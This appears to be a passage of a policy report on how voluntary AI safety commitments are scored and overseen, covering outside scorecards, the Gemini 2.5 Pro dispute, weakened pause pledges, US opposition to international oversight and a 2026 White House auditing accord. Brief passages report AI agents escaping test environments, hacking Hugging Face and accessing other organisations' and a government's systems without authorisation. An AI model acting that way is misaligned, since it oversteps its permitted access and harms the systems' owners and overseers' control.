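Some companies already stay away, even though the OECD does not verify the reports. Meta and xAI have never reported, and more than a third of the first-round participants had not returned by late November 2026. Verification might drive away more companies, but the lack of it may also discourage careful ones. Bogen and colleagues noted that good practices do little for a company's reputation if outsiders can't tell them apart from a competitor's, while companies with weaker practices have a reason to resist any comparison that would expose them. Responsible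 Care had the same problem when it let chemical companies grade themselves.

If some companies left, the public would lose less where their reports had mostly repackaged information from their own websites, because readers could still find it there. The larger loss might be inside the companies, if managers no longer had to gather answers from different departments once a year. The G7 could protect that benefit by keeping the full questionnaire voluntary and unscored and asking companies to accept outside checks on only a few precise claims, such as whether they published test results with every major release.

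## Outside groups begin scoring the companies, 2024 to 2026

No official body judged whether AI companies were keeping their voluntary principles, so academics, non-profits and campaigners tried to do it themselves. They had no right to enter a company or read its records, and worked mostly from what the companies chose to publish. Many focused on promises companies made at a summit in Seoul.

### The promises made at Seoul

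On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had accepted. By February 2025 the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed 20 companies. The signatories included Meta, xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), none of which has filed a report with the OECD.

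*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main promises. Companies would assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and decide in advance what to do if a model reached one. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't bring the risk below the threshold. Each company had to publish a safety framework covering these commitments by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks and to disclose whether outsiders, such as government AI safety institutes, had helped test them.

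This was more specific than most of the G7 code, and the promise to stop was unusually strong. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the two governments did not appoint anyone to check whether the companies complied. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four major developers had agreed at the previous summit to let the British institute test models before release, but Politico had reported that three of them had not yet done so. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, a spokesperson said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

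*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the commitments but complained that almost nobody looked at what existing safety frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. People mostly noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks and others didn't.

### Who published a framework

The deadline prompted companies to publish safety policies, several of them in the week of the Paris summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with published policies, up from the three that the forum post had mentioned in May 2024. Eight of the 20 signatories still had none in November 2025, nine months after the deadline. Six of the original 16 signatories were missing from METR's list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu (Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.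 Z.ai and Mistral still hadn't published a framework by June 2026.

The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that monitors technology companies, reported in February 2025 that most of the 16 original signatories had not met every component of the promise. It included Meta among them, although Meta is on METR's list, because METR recorded which policies existed and the Midas Project judged what they contained.

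Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) work at SaferAI, the non-profit that also helped design the OECD questionnaire. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they used 65 weighted criteria to compare the twelve frameworks with risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, which they acknowledge may be unsurprising in such a young field. They also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them. A company could therefore satisfy the Seoul promise by publishing a framework so vague that nobody outside could show the company had violated it.

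### How a company earns one mark

The White House commitments of 2023 had the same problem. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to solve it by splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. They applied these to the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team counted only information that the companies themselves had released by 31 December 2024.

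OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than a year before it.

One indicator, for example, covered the companies' promise to the White House that they would protect model weights with a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to notice employees who might steal them. Wang and colleagues gave a company the mark if they found public evidence that it ran such a programme for its models or AI services.

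- Anthropic got the mark because its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, indicated that it had an insider risk programme.
- IBM sells related security services to its clients, but the researchers found no clear statement that it used them when training its own Granite models. It got zero.
- Apple got zero because they found nothing relevant at all.

Each mark is worth 3.3 percentage points, so without that passage in its policy Anthropic would have tied with Google.

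If Varnholt, the invented developer, ran an excellent programme but kept it secret, perhaps for a good security reason, it would get the same zero as a competitor that had never thought about the problem. Anthropic's mark is evidence that Anthropic described a programme, but not that the programme would catch a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and define a zero as a failure to find sufficient public proof.

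Companies could also earn marks without doing anything. Anthropic received all four marks for watermarking by default because its models did not produce images or sound. All 16 companies got a mark for belonging to the same government-run consortium. Meta got a mark for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

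The results for model weight security also contain a mistake. The article's text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but the table of individual scores gives it all three marks. If the text is right, Palantir's total is 37% and the average for weight security is 17%; if the table is right, they are 47% and 23%. The average is poor either way, but it probably understates what companies do, because they have to keep so much about their security secret.

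The study is better evidence about disclosure than about whether the White House commitments changed companies' behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the White House had attracted companies that were already doing much of what it asked. Responsible Care, in contrast, attracted the heavier polluters.

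### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published the best-known grades. Its first index, in 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic got a C, no other company scored above D+, and Meta failed. A failing grade is likely to embarrass a named company, although *Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying, "The purpose of this is not to shame anybody."

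The Future of Life Institute published the newest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July, using evidence collected up to 3 June. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff gathered public documents, press reports and the results of other researchers' safety tests on the models. They also sent each company 35 questions, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

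Anthropic came first again with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got a C, and Meta (1.32) a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, did not answer the survey.

A reader can't reproduce these grades. The institute keeps individual experts' marks confidential, and without fixed weights, two experts could reach quite different results from the same evidence. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company could reasonably decline to do either without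 breaking a promise.

The index has one advantage over the White House study because it looks beyond companies' descriptions of themselves. For example, reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other attempts to suppress dissent. Still, the institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. In its entry on the Seoul commitments, the institute relied on Anthropic's own survey answer to record that the company had "substantially implemented" its framework.

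### Where the scorers agree

Both groups of scorers rated four of the same frontier developers, and both looked at how the companies test their models for danger.

| Company | Overall, Wang and colleagues (end of 2024) | Overall, Future of Life Institute (June 2026) | Red-teaming, Wang and colleagues | Risk assessment, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | 100% | C+ |
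| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | 100% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C | 67% | C+ |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | 67% | D+ |

Both studies rank the companies in nearly the same order, but their scores give very different impressions. Anthropic got full marks for red-teaming in the White House study because it described internal and external tests that covered the risks on the White House's list. The institute's reviewers also wanted to know how independent the testers were, and one of them objected that Anthropic had "no independent audit". Both judgements can be correct, but a newspaper that reported only Anthropic's 100% or only its C+ would mislead its readers. The two scores were also given a year and a half apart.

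SaferAI's 2025 ratings of companies' risk management were harsher, ranging from 18% for xAI to 35% for Anthropic. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%.

The scorers read many of the same documents, and the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six areas, so their similar rankings don't confirm that the top companies are the safest. A company that publishes long reports will tend to do well with all the scorers.

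The index offers slight evidence that a company can have better safety documents than another but worse results. For safety frameworks, Meta got a C- and Alibaba Cloud, which hasn't published one, got a D-. For current harms, where the evidence includes tests of the models and real incidents, Meta got a D- and Alibaba Cloud got a C-. This is only one pair of companies, and the tests cover everyday misbehaviour better than catastrophic risks. Meta's grade for current harms also reflected its record on children's safety, which has a lot to do with its social networks.

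Scoring can also discourage candour. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing fitted in with its internal use of a model. It admitted that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of "broad internal use", and the institute told it to assess the risks of internal use earlier. OpenAI still shared the best grade for risk assessment, so its candour may not have hurt it much. But the other companies avoided this criticism by not disclosing the information.

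### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Scorecards rarely accuse a company of breaking a particular promise on a particular date. Google faced that accusation in 2025.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, in late March 2025 without a model card, the document describing how a developer built and tested a model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw this as a violation of Google's promises to the White House and at Seoul. Google said that the March version was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. Varnholt might have made the same defence of its own March release, but the defence was weaker for Google because it had already opened the model to ordinary users of its Gemini app.

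Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch, and a fuller report at the end of the month. In the fuller report, Google mentioned outside testers but did not disclose whether the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, was one of them.

On 29 August a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians took up the complaint in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The letter, *Dear Sir Demis* (PauseAI UK, 2025), accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" and cited paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments. The activist group PauseAI UK organised it, and its members emailed their representatives asking them to sign. According to TIME, the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. Nolan (2025) also covered the letter in *British lawmakers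 accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.

Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the UK institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. But it confirmed that the institute had received the model only after its release.

The parliamentarians had a good case on timing, because the card was visibly missing in March and the public had a powerful new model for several weeks without the promised safety information. They had a weaker case if they meant that Google hadn't tested the model, because a late report is not evidence of that. Meta and xAI generally published less about their safety tests than Google did, but British politicians have more influence over DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

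Nobody settled the dispute, so Google could keep saying it had honored its commitments. The 60 signatories were members of Parliament writing as individuals, with no power to demand Google's testing records, and neither government that had announced the commitments issued a finding.

Google's behaviour seems to have improved after the letter. When it released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card at the same time and said it had given the UK institute early access. The early access matters more than the card, because testers who see a model before release can at least warn the company while there is time to fix a problem. It is hard to know how much the letter contributed, because new EU obligations for general-purpose models had started to apply that August, and Google had signed the accompanying code. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still complained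 that Google DeepMind had no formal audit, and noted that it paid some of its outside testers.

### The weakened promises to pause

By mid-2026 the scorers had a more serious and better-supported complaint. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Anyone can check this without a whistleblower or internal records by comparing the old and new versions of each company's framework.

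Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI's revised framework let it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaved differently. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier commitment and that Meta had also backed away from its own. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

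The companies can argue that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, a less careful one may release the same dangerous model a few months later. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would join on terms they could all verify. But these proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stayed above the threshold also made no exception, at least as quoted, for what competitors were doing.

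None of this proves that any of the four companies has released a model that its old policy would have stopped. So far, the documented changes are to the written policies, but those policies were most of the commitment. A company can avoid breaking its original promise by rewriting the threshold before a model reaches it.

Publicity had little visible effect. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with the weakened pledges and gave the index's grades further down, so the specific accusation reached an audience. The institute urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their changes. Yet Anthropic kept its C+ from the previous edition, and its safety framework still earned the highest grade of the nine because the rest of it was more detailed than the other companies' frameworks.

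## The United States rejects international oversight of AI, 2025 to 2026

While outside groups were scoring the companies, the US government became more opposed to letting any international body do so. In 2023, the Biden administration reportedly opposed a specific proposal to check companies against the G7 code and name violators. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, American officials objected to international codes and institutions in general, and eventually to talks that might lead to them.

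### Paris and New York, 2025

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Seoul meeting. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) quotes him saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. According to Deseret News (2025), he refused to sign the summit's final statement. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of cautious, European-style regulation. His main target seems to have been regulation, particularly Europe's, rather than international institutions.

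The White House addressed those institutions in its AI Action Plan that July. It supported cooperation between "likeminded nations" but complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct" with cultural aims at odds with American values, according to the passage quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The passage does not name the G7 code, which the Biden administration had helped to write less than two years earlier. That code could fairly be called vague, though CSIS had treated its vagueness as a reason to make it more precise.

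Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance", according to the NBC News report *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The next day the General Assembly opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes as a forum for member states to express their views. The American delegation argued that the UN was the wrong venue and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

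A month later, American diplomats put the position in writing for the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) calls efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive". In the same statement, the United States asks all member states to "hold violators accountable" when they break arms control treaties. The two positions are consistent, because governments formally accept the treaties that bind them. But the positions also fit the older American pattern of supporting pressure on other governments while resisting international judgements of American companies.

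### New Delhi, Evian and Geneva, 2026

Kratsios led the American delegation to the next AI summit, in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said on 20 February, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He added that the administration had "now said many times" that this was its view.

The companies brought a different message to the G7 summit in Evian, France, that June. They said frontier AI needs global rules, but American strategic interests were increasingly shaping those rules, Li (2026) reported in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*.

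In July, 170 countries took part in a session of the UN dialogue in Geneva. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay (2026) called for independent testers to examine new systems against agreed thresholds before release, publication of developers' safety protocols, and monitoring of incidents after release. They also asked the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the G7 code and the Seoul commitments. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay had led the talks on safety, but the 170 countries had not agreed to their recommendations. If the UN acted on the recommendations, the G7's voluntary principles would move into the forum that the United States distrusted most.

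### What the G20 ministers agreed

In 2026 the United States chaired the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia as well as the G7 countries. The G20's technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Before the meeting, a White House official said Washington would press them not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Reuters, as cited in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

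The G20 ministers' agreement, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". It asks governments to use existing rules for each sector where they can, write new ones only for problems that existing law can't handle, and consider what they could lose by adopting a technology late. The principles describe international cooperation as voluntary and do not mention monitoring developers or checking whether they keep their promises.

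The White House official had said Washington would ask for a promise not to create oversight bodies, but the ministers made no such promise. Their sentence on sovereignty ends by "allowing for engagement in international discussions". A government could accept all these principles and still support a voluntary scheme for checking companies against the G7 code. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, called the meeting "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The ministers may have agreed more easily because the text left out the most contentious American request.

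As of 5 December 2026, the G20 leaders had not met; Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists their summit for 14 and 15 December. On 4 December, RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026) reported that negotiators still disagreed about some sections of the draft declaration. The September principles are therefore a guide to what the United States wants from the summit, but the leaders could still agree on something stronger or weaker, or on nothing.

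### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July, autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

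France, which held the Council's presidency, had invited the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and a co-founder of Hugging Face to speak. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and assessing their risks, and for a fast incident-reporting system. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess those capabilities for themselves. His proposal is fairly close to the outside check that the G7's arrangements lack, although it concerned what models can do, while the EU had wanted to know whether companies had kept their commitments.

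Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. A year earlier, he had objected to centralised control by international bodies. This time he took part in the discussion but also warned about talks that might lead to such control.

Other governments were divided. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for China's state news agency, summarises the speeches at the Security Council. France's foreign minister urged countries to write rules together within the UN, and Britain's foreign secretary said governments had to ensure that AI companies were transparent. Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide its own controls. On that point, the United States was closer to Russia than to its G7 partners France and Britain.

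### The reasons officials give

American officials most often cite sovereignty, arguing that each country should decide how to govern AI rather than leave the decision to an international body. This is a strong objection to an authority that could give companies orders. It applies less directly to the EU's 2023 proposal, under which officials would have published non-binding findings about companies' voluntary promises. Still, foreign officials would have been judging American companies, and their findings could have hurt those companies.

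The administration openly gives competition with China as another reason for rejecting international oversight. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the AI Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a policy action. In the plan, the administration also accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. This could justify keeping oversight away from the UN, where China has a permanent seat on the Security Council, but it is a poor argument against monitoring by the G7, which China does not belong to.

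Officials also say that oversight would slow innovation. In New Delhi, Kratsios warned against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralised control". Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told an audience in Brussels in April 2026 that Europe was falling behind in technology and would need years to recover, according to Nextgov. Any delay depends on when the check happens. An agency that must approve a model before release can hold it up for months, while an inspector who compares last year's report with the company's records takes up some staff time but doesn't delay a launch.

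The administration distrusts the UN and similar bodies for more than their slowness. Helberg described the White House as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". According to CSIS, Kratsios suggested in 2025 that other governments worried about the wrong things, and he called existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, an "ideological fixation". A government that believes this has good reason not to let international officials choose what to inspect. But the administration has since become more concerned about some dangers. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government their models before release, to review for cybersecurity and national security problems.

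The final concern is censorship. Vance promised in Paris that American AI would not be "co-opted into a tool for authoritarian censorship", according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Says AI Will Never Replace Humans*. He had some grounds for concern, since a platform could improve its published score under the EU's hate speech code by deleting lawful posts. But this concern has little to do with other voluntary principles, such as protecting model weights from theft or publishing safety test results on time.

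### What critics infer

Critics suspect that the principles also serve American power. The newsletter Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* describes the rejection of UN governance as part of a nationalist programme, and argues that effective global governance is hard to imagine when one of the two leading AI powers opposes it. CSIS infers from Kratsios's remarks that the administration wants to minimise the role of international bodies rather than try to counter China by leading them.

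The administration is open about wanting the United States to stay ahead in AI. Vance said in Paris that the country was the leader in AI and that the administration planned "to keep it that way", in the extract published in the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. *Kratsios On AI*, a supportive piece from the Lexington Institute, went further and took the message of the 2025 speech to be that America would lead "in perpetuity". Critics claim that sovereignty is partly a cover for this ambition. That is hard to prove, because a government can sincerely believe in national control and also benefit from it.

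Another inference is that officials are protecting American companies. Stan thought the guest list at Chapel Hill showed how the administration saw the subject. Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, attended in person, and Elon Musk joined by video. But three weeks later, Altman asked the Security Council for the kind of international standards that Kratsios distrusted. If the administration is acting for the developers, it is going further than some of them have publicly asked. The developers have said less about wanting anyone to publish their failures, and their interests may be closer to the administration's on that subject.

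Rejecting international oversight also puts the United States at risk, whatever anyone's motives. Axios (2025) pointed out that after a future AI disaster, the country might be outside any global agreement on how to deal with it.

### What the United States accepts

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement to protect the supply chains behind advanced AI. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a State Department initiative begun in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and energy.

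The declaration's definition of sensitive technology extends to software, know-how and raw materials, and its definition of critical infrastructure includes ports, power systems and digital platforms, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The governments proposed five working groups and agreed to cooperate against economic coercion, but they did not adopt a common list of controlled technologies or any binding export restrictions. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) noted that they also had not specified how they would carry out the commitments or how the public could evaluate the results. The declaration therefore has much the same monitoring gap as the G7 code.

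A separate State Department project, the proposed Silicon Highway, comes closer to an outside check. It would begin in Panama and combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to identify risky shipments. Companies that qualified as trusted shippers would get faster processing. National customs authorities would still make the decisions. The department offered up to $50 million for the work, but Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had received the money. The proposal suggests that American officials don't object to cross-border checks on private companies when the aim is to protect sensitive goods.

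They also support some common standards. An official in the Office of the National Cyber Director said the government would use diplomacy to promote American standards for AI cybersecurity (Starks, 2026, *U.S. wants to push its view of AI cybersecurity standards*). The Carolina Principles endorse international standards that specify a result and let companies decide how to achieve it. Such standards depend on agreed ways of measuring what a system does, which an outside monitor would also need. In June, Helberg described talks with other countries about jointly identifying "real-world harms", such as cyberattacks and deepfakes, but said the administration had not decided how far to go.

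The administration also has not stopped the G7's reporting framework. American officials evidently tolerate voluntary promises, self-reporting and shared technical standards. They object when an international body would gain the authority to judge how American developers behave. That authority first matters at the outside check, one of the five steps from a developer's promise to publicly naming the developer, and the finding requires it.

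Some EU members reportedly object to Pax Silica on sovereignty grounds, much as the United States objects to international oversight of AI. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the declaration later that week, but Guancha reported that some EU members thought Washington's proposed rules were too broad and might limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology.

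### The Biden and Trump positions compared

The Biden and Trump administrations both preferred voluntary commitments from companies and wanted other countries to follow an American model. Biden's officials promoted the White House commitments abroad, while Trump's officials promote cybersecurity standards. If the 2023 report was right, neither administration wanted an international body to publicly name American developers that break voluntary principles.

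The two administrations differ more in what they would sign. Biden's negotiators accepted a G7 code that at least mentioned monitoring. The Trump administration has criticised international codes of conduct in general and asked the G20 not to create institutions that might enforce one. It has also explained its position publicly, whereas the reasons for the American position in 2023 can only be inferred. A diplomat who revived the EU's proposal today would have to defend the idea of an international monitor before anyone discussed the details.

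The Biden and Trump administrations differ less in their domestic AI policies than in their speeches. Biden's executive order required developers to share safety test results, while Trump's asks them to provide early access to models voluntarily. Both presidents wanted American officials to see what the companies were building. For outside checks, the Trump administration also prefers a domestic arrangement, a September 2026 accord under which companies hire their own auditors.

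### China's offer and its limits

China has taken the opposite position in public. In September 2025, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a central role for the UN. A year later, its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called at the Security Council for closer international cooperation on AI. When the United States and its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a foreign ministry spokesperson described AI as the common property of humanity and criticised closed, exclusive groups, according to Guancha. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily more bluntly accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

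CSIS argues that Beijing sees UN governance as a way to weaken America's lead and gain influence while Washington withdraws from international bodies. This may be right, but the offer would still have some value, since governments often join institutions for selfish reasons and then have to follow the rules.

China's willingness to let outsiders inspect its own developers is more doubtful. In Shang and Tan's summary, Fu asked for solidarity and for equal attention to development and safety, which commits China to very little. An inspector who read a Chinese developer's records might also learn which chips it had used, which is sensitive while the United States restricts exports of advanced semiconductors to China.

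The record of Chinese companies offers little evidence either way. None has reported to the OECD, but China is not a member. Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework, but so did the French company Mistral.

The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents among the developments of that September. The deal doesn't show whether either government would accept inspection, because governments can warn each other about an accident without letting foreign inspectors into a company.

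## The American alternative: auditors hired by the companies, 2026

While American officials were telling other governments that no international body should oversee AI, they were negotiating with the largest American developers about scrutiny at home. The talks produced two voluntary arrangements. Companies can let federal officials examine a model before its release, and six of them have agreed to hire auditors to check their safety controls. Neither arrangement has an announced procedure for telling the public that a company fell short.

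### The June order and the unpublished framework

The pre-release reviews stem from Trump's June 2026 executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Officials finished a framework for them in August but did not publish it.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them. There is less obvious reason to keep the procedure secret. Unless it is published, outsiders can't tell how long before release a company should hand over its model, or what officials do if they find a serious problem. If Varnholt, the invented developer, submitted a model on Monday and released it on Tuesday, it could truthfully say that the government had received the model before release. The British parliamentarians who accused Google of testing too late could at least point to a public text.

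OpenAI had asked for something more formal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal framework published on 2 June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint, lists its most important requirements as evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a gate for government procurement. The commentary describes them as "a sequence with unstated prerequisites" rather than a simple list. For example, somebody has to write a standard before an auditor can measure a company against it, a problem the White House ran into a few months later.

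### The summer's test incidents

During the summer, while developers were testing their AI models, some of the models entered outside computer systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed security concerns that staff raised months before the intrusions. The same day, leaders of six companies, including OpenAI's president, went to the White House to sign a safety agreement.

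### The Joint Commitment, clause by clause

The agreement has two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The second name follows an order Trump signed the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The text is about a page long, plus a page of signatures.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. (Some accounts list SpaceX, which now owns xAI.) Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the first White House commitments in 2023, did not sign. Meta and xAI, which did sign, have never filed a report with the OECD.

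Mascellino says companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits. These start with internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, or roughly whether it behaves as its developers intend. The monitoring should continue through training and deployment and cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

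That last duty is probably the easiest in the accord for an outsider to test, because the victim of an intrusion doesn't work for the developer and can report it. A signatory whose model broke into someone else's network would have trouble arguing that it had kept this part of the agreement, whereas almost any developer could claim to monitor alignment.

Each company should also have an internal team that checks whether its controls work as intended and whether the company has fixed the problems it identified. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls are working.

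An independent committee of the company's board of directors oversees the arrangement. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. This could help in a case like the one the New York Times described, because an auditor could take a warning that executives had dismissed to directors with the power to overrule them.

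The companies also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards and good practice. They acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to them regardless.

The accord has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this was not the same as enforceable. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House did not announce an enforcement mechanism.

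### The deadlines for December and January

The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The White House published the dates on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the five commitments. An outsider could check some of them much more fully than others.

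| Deadline | What each company committed to | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces a team, but not whether anyone listens to it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company or the auditor confirms the contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether a roadmap appears, and later whether the company keeps to it |
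| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | Whether the company discloses a meeting, though it promised only to aim for one |

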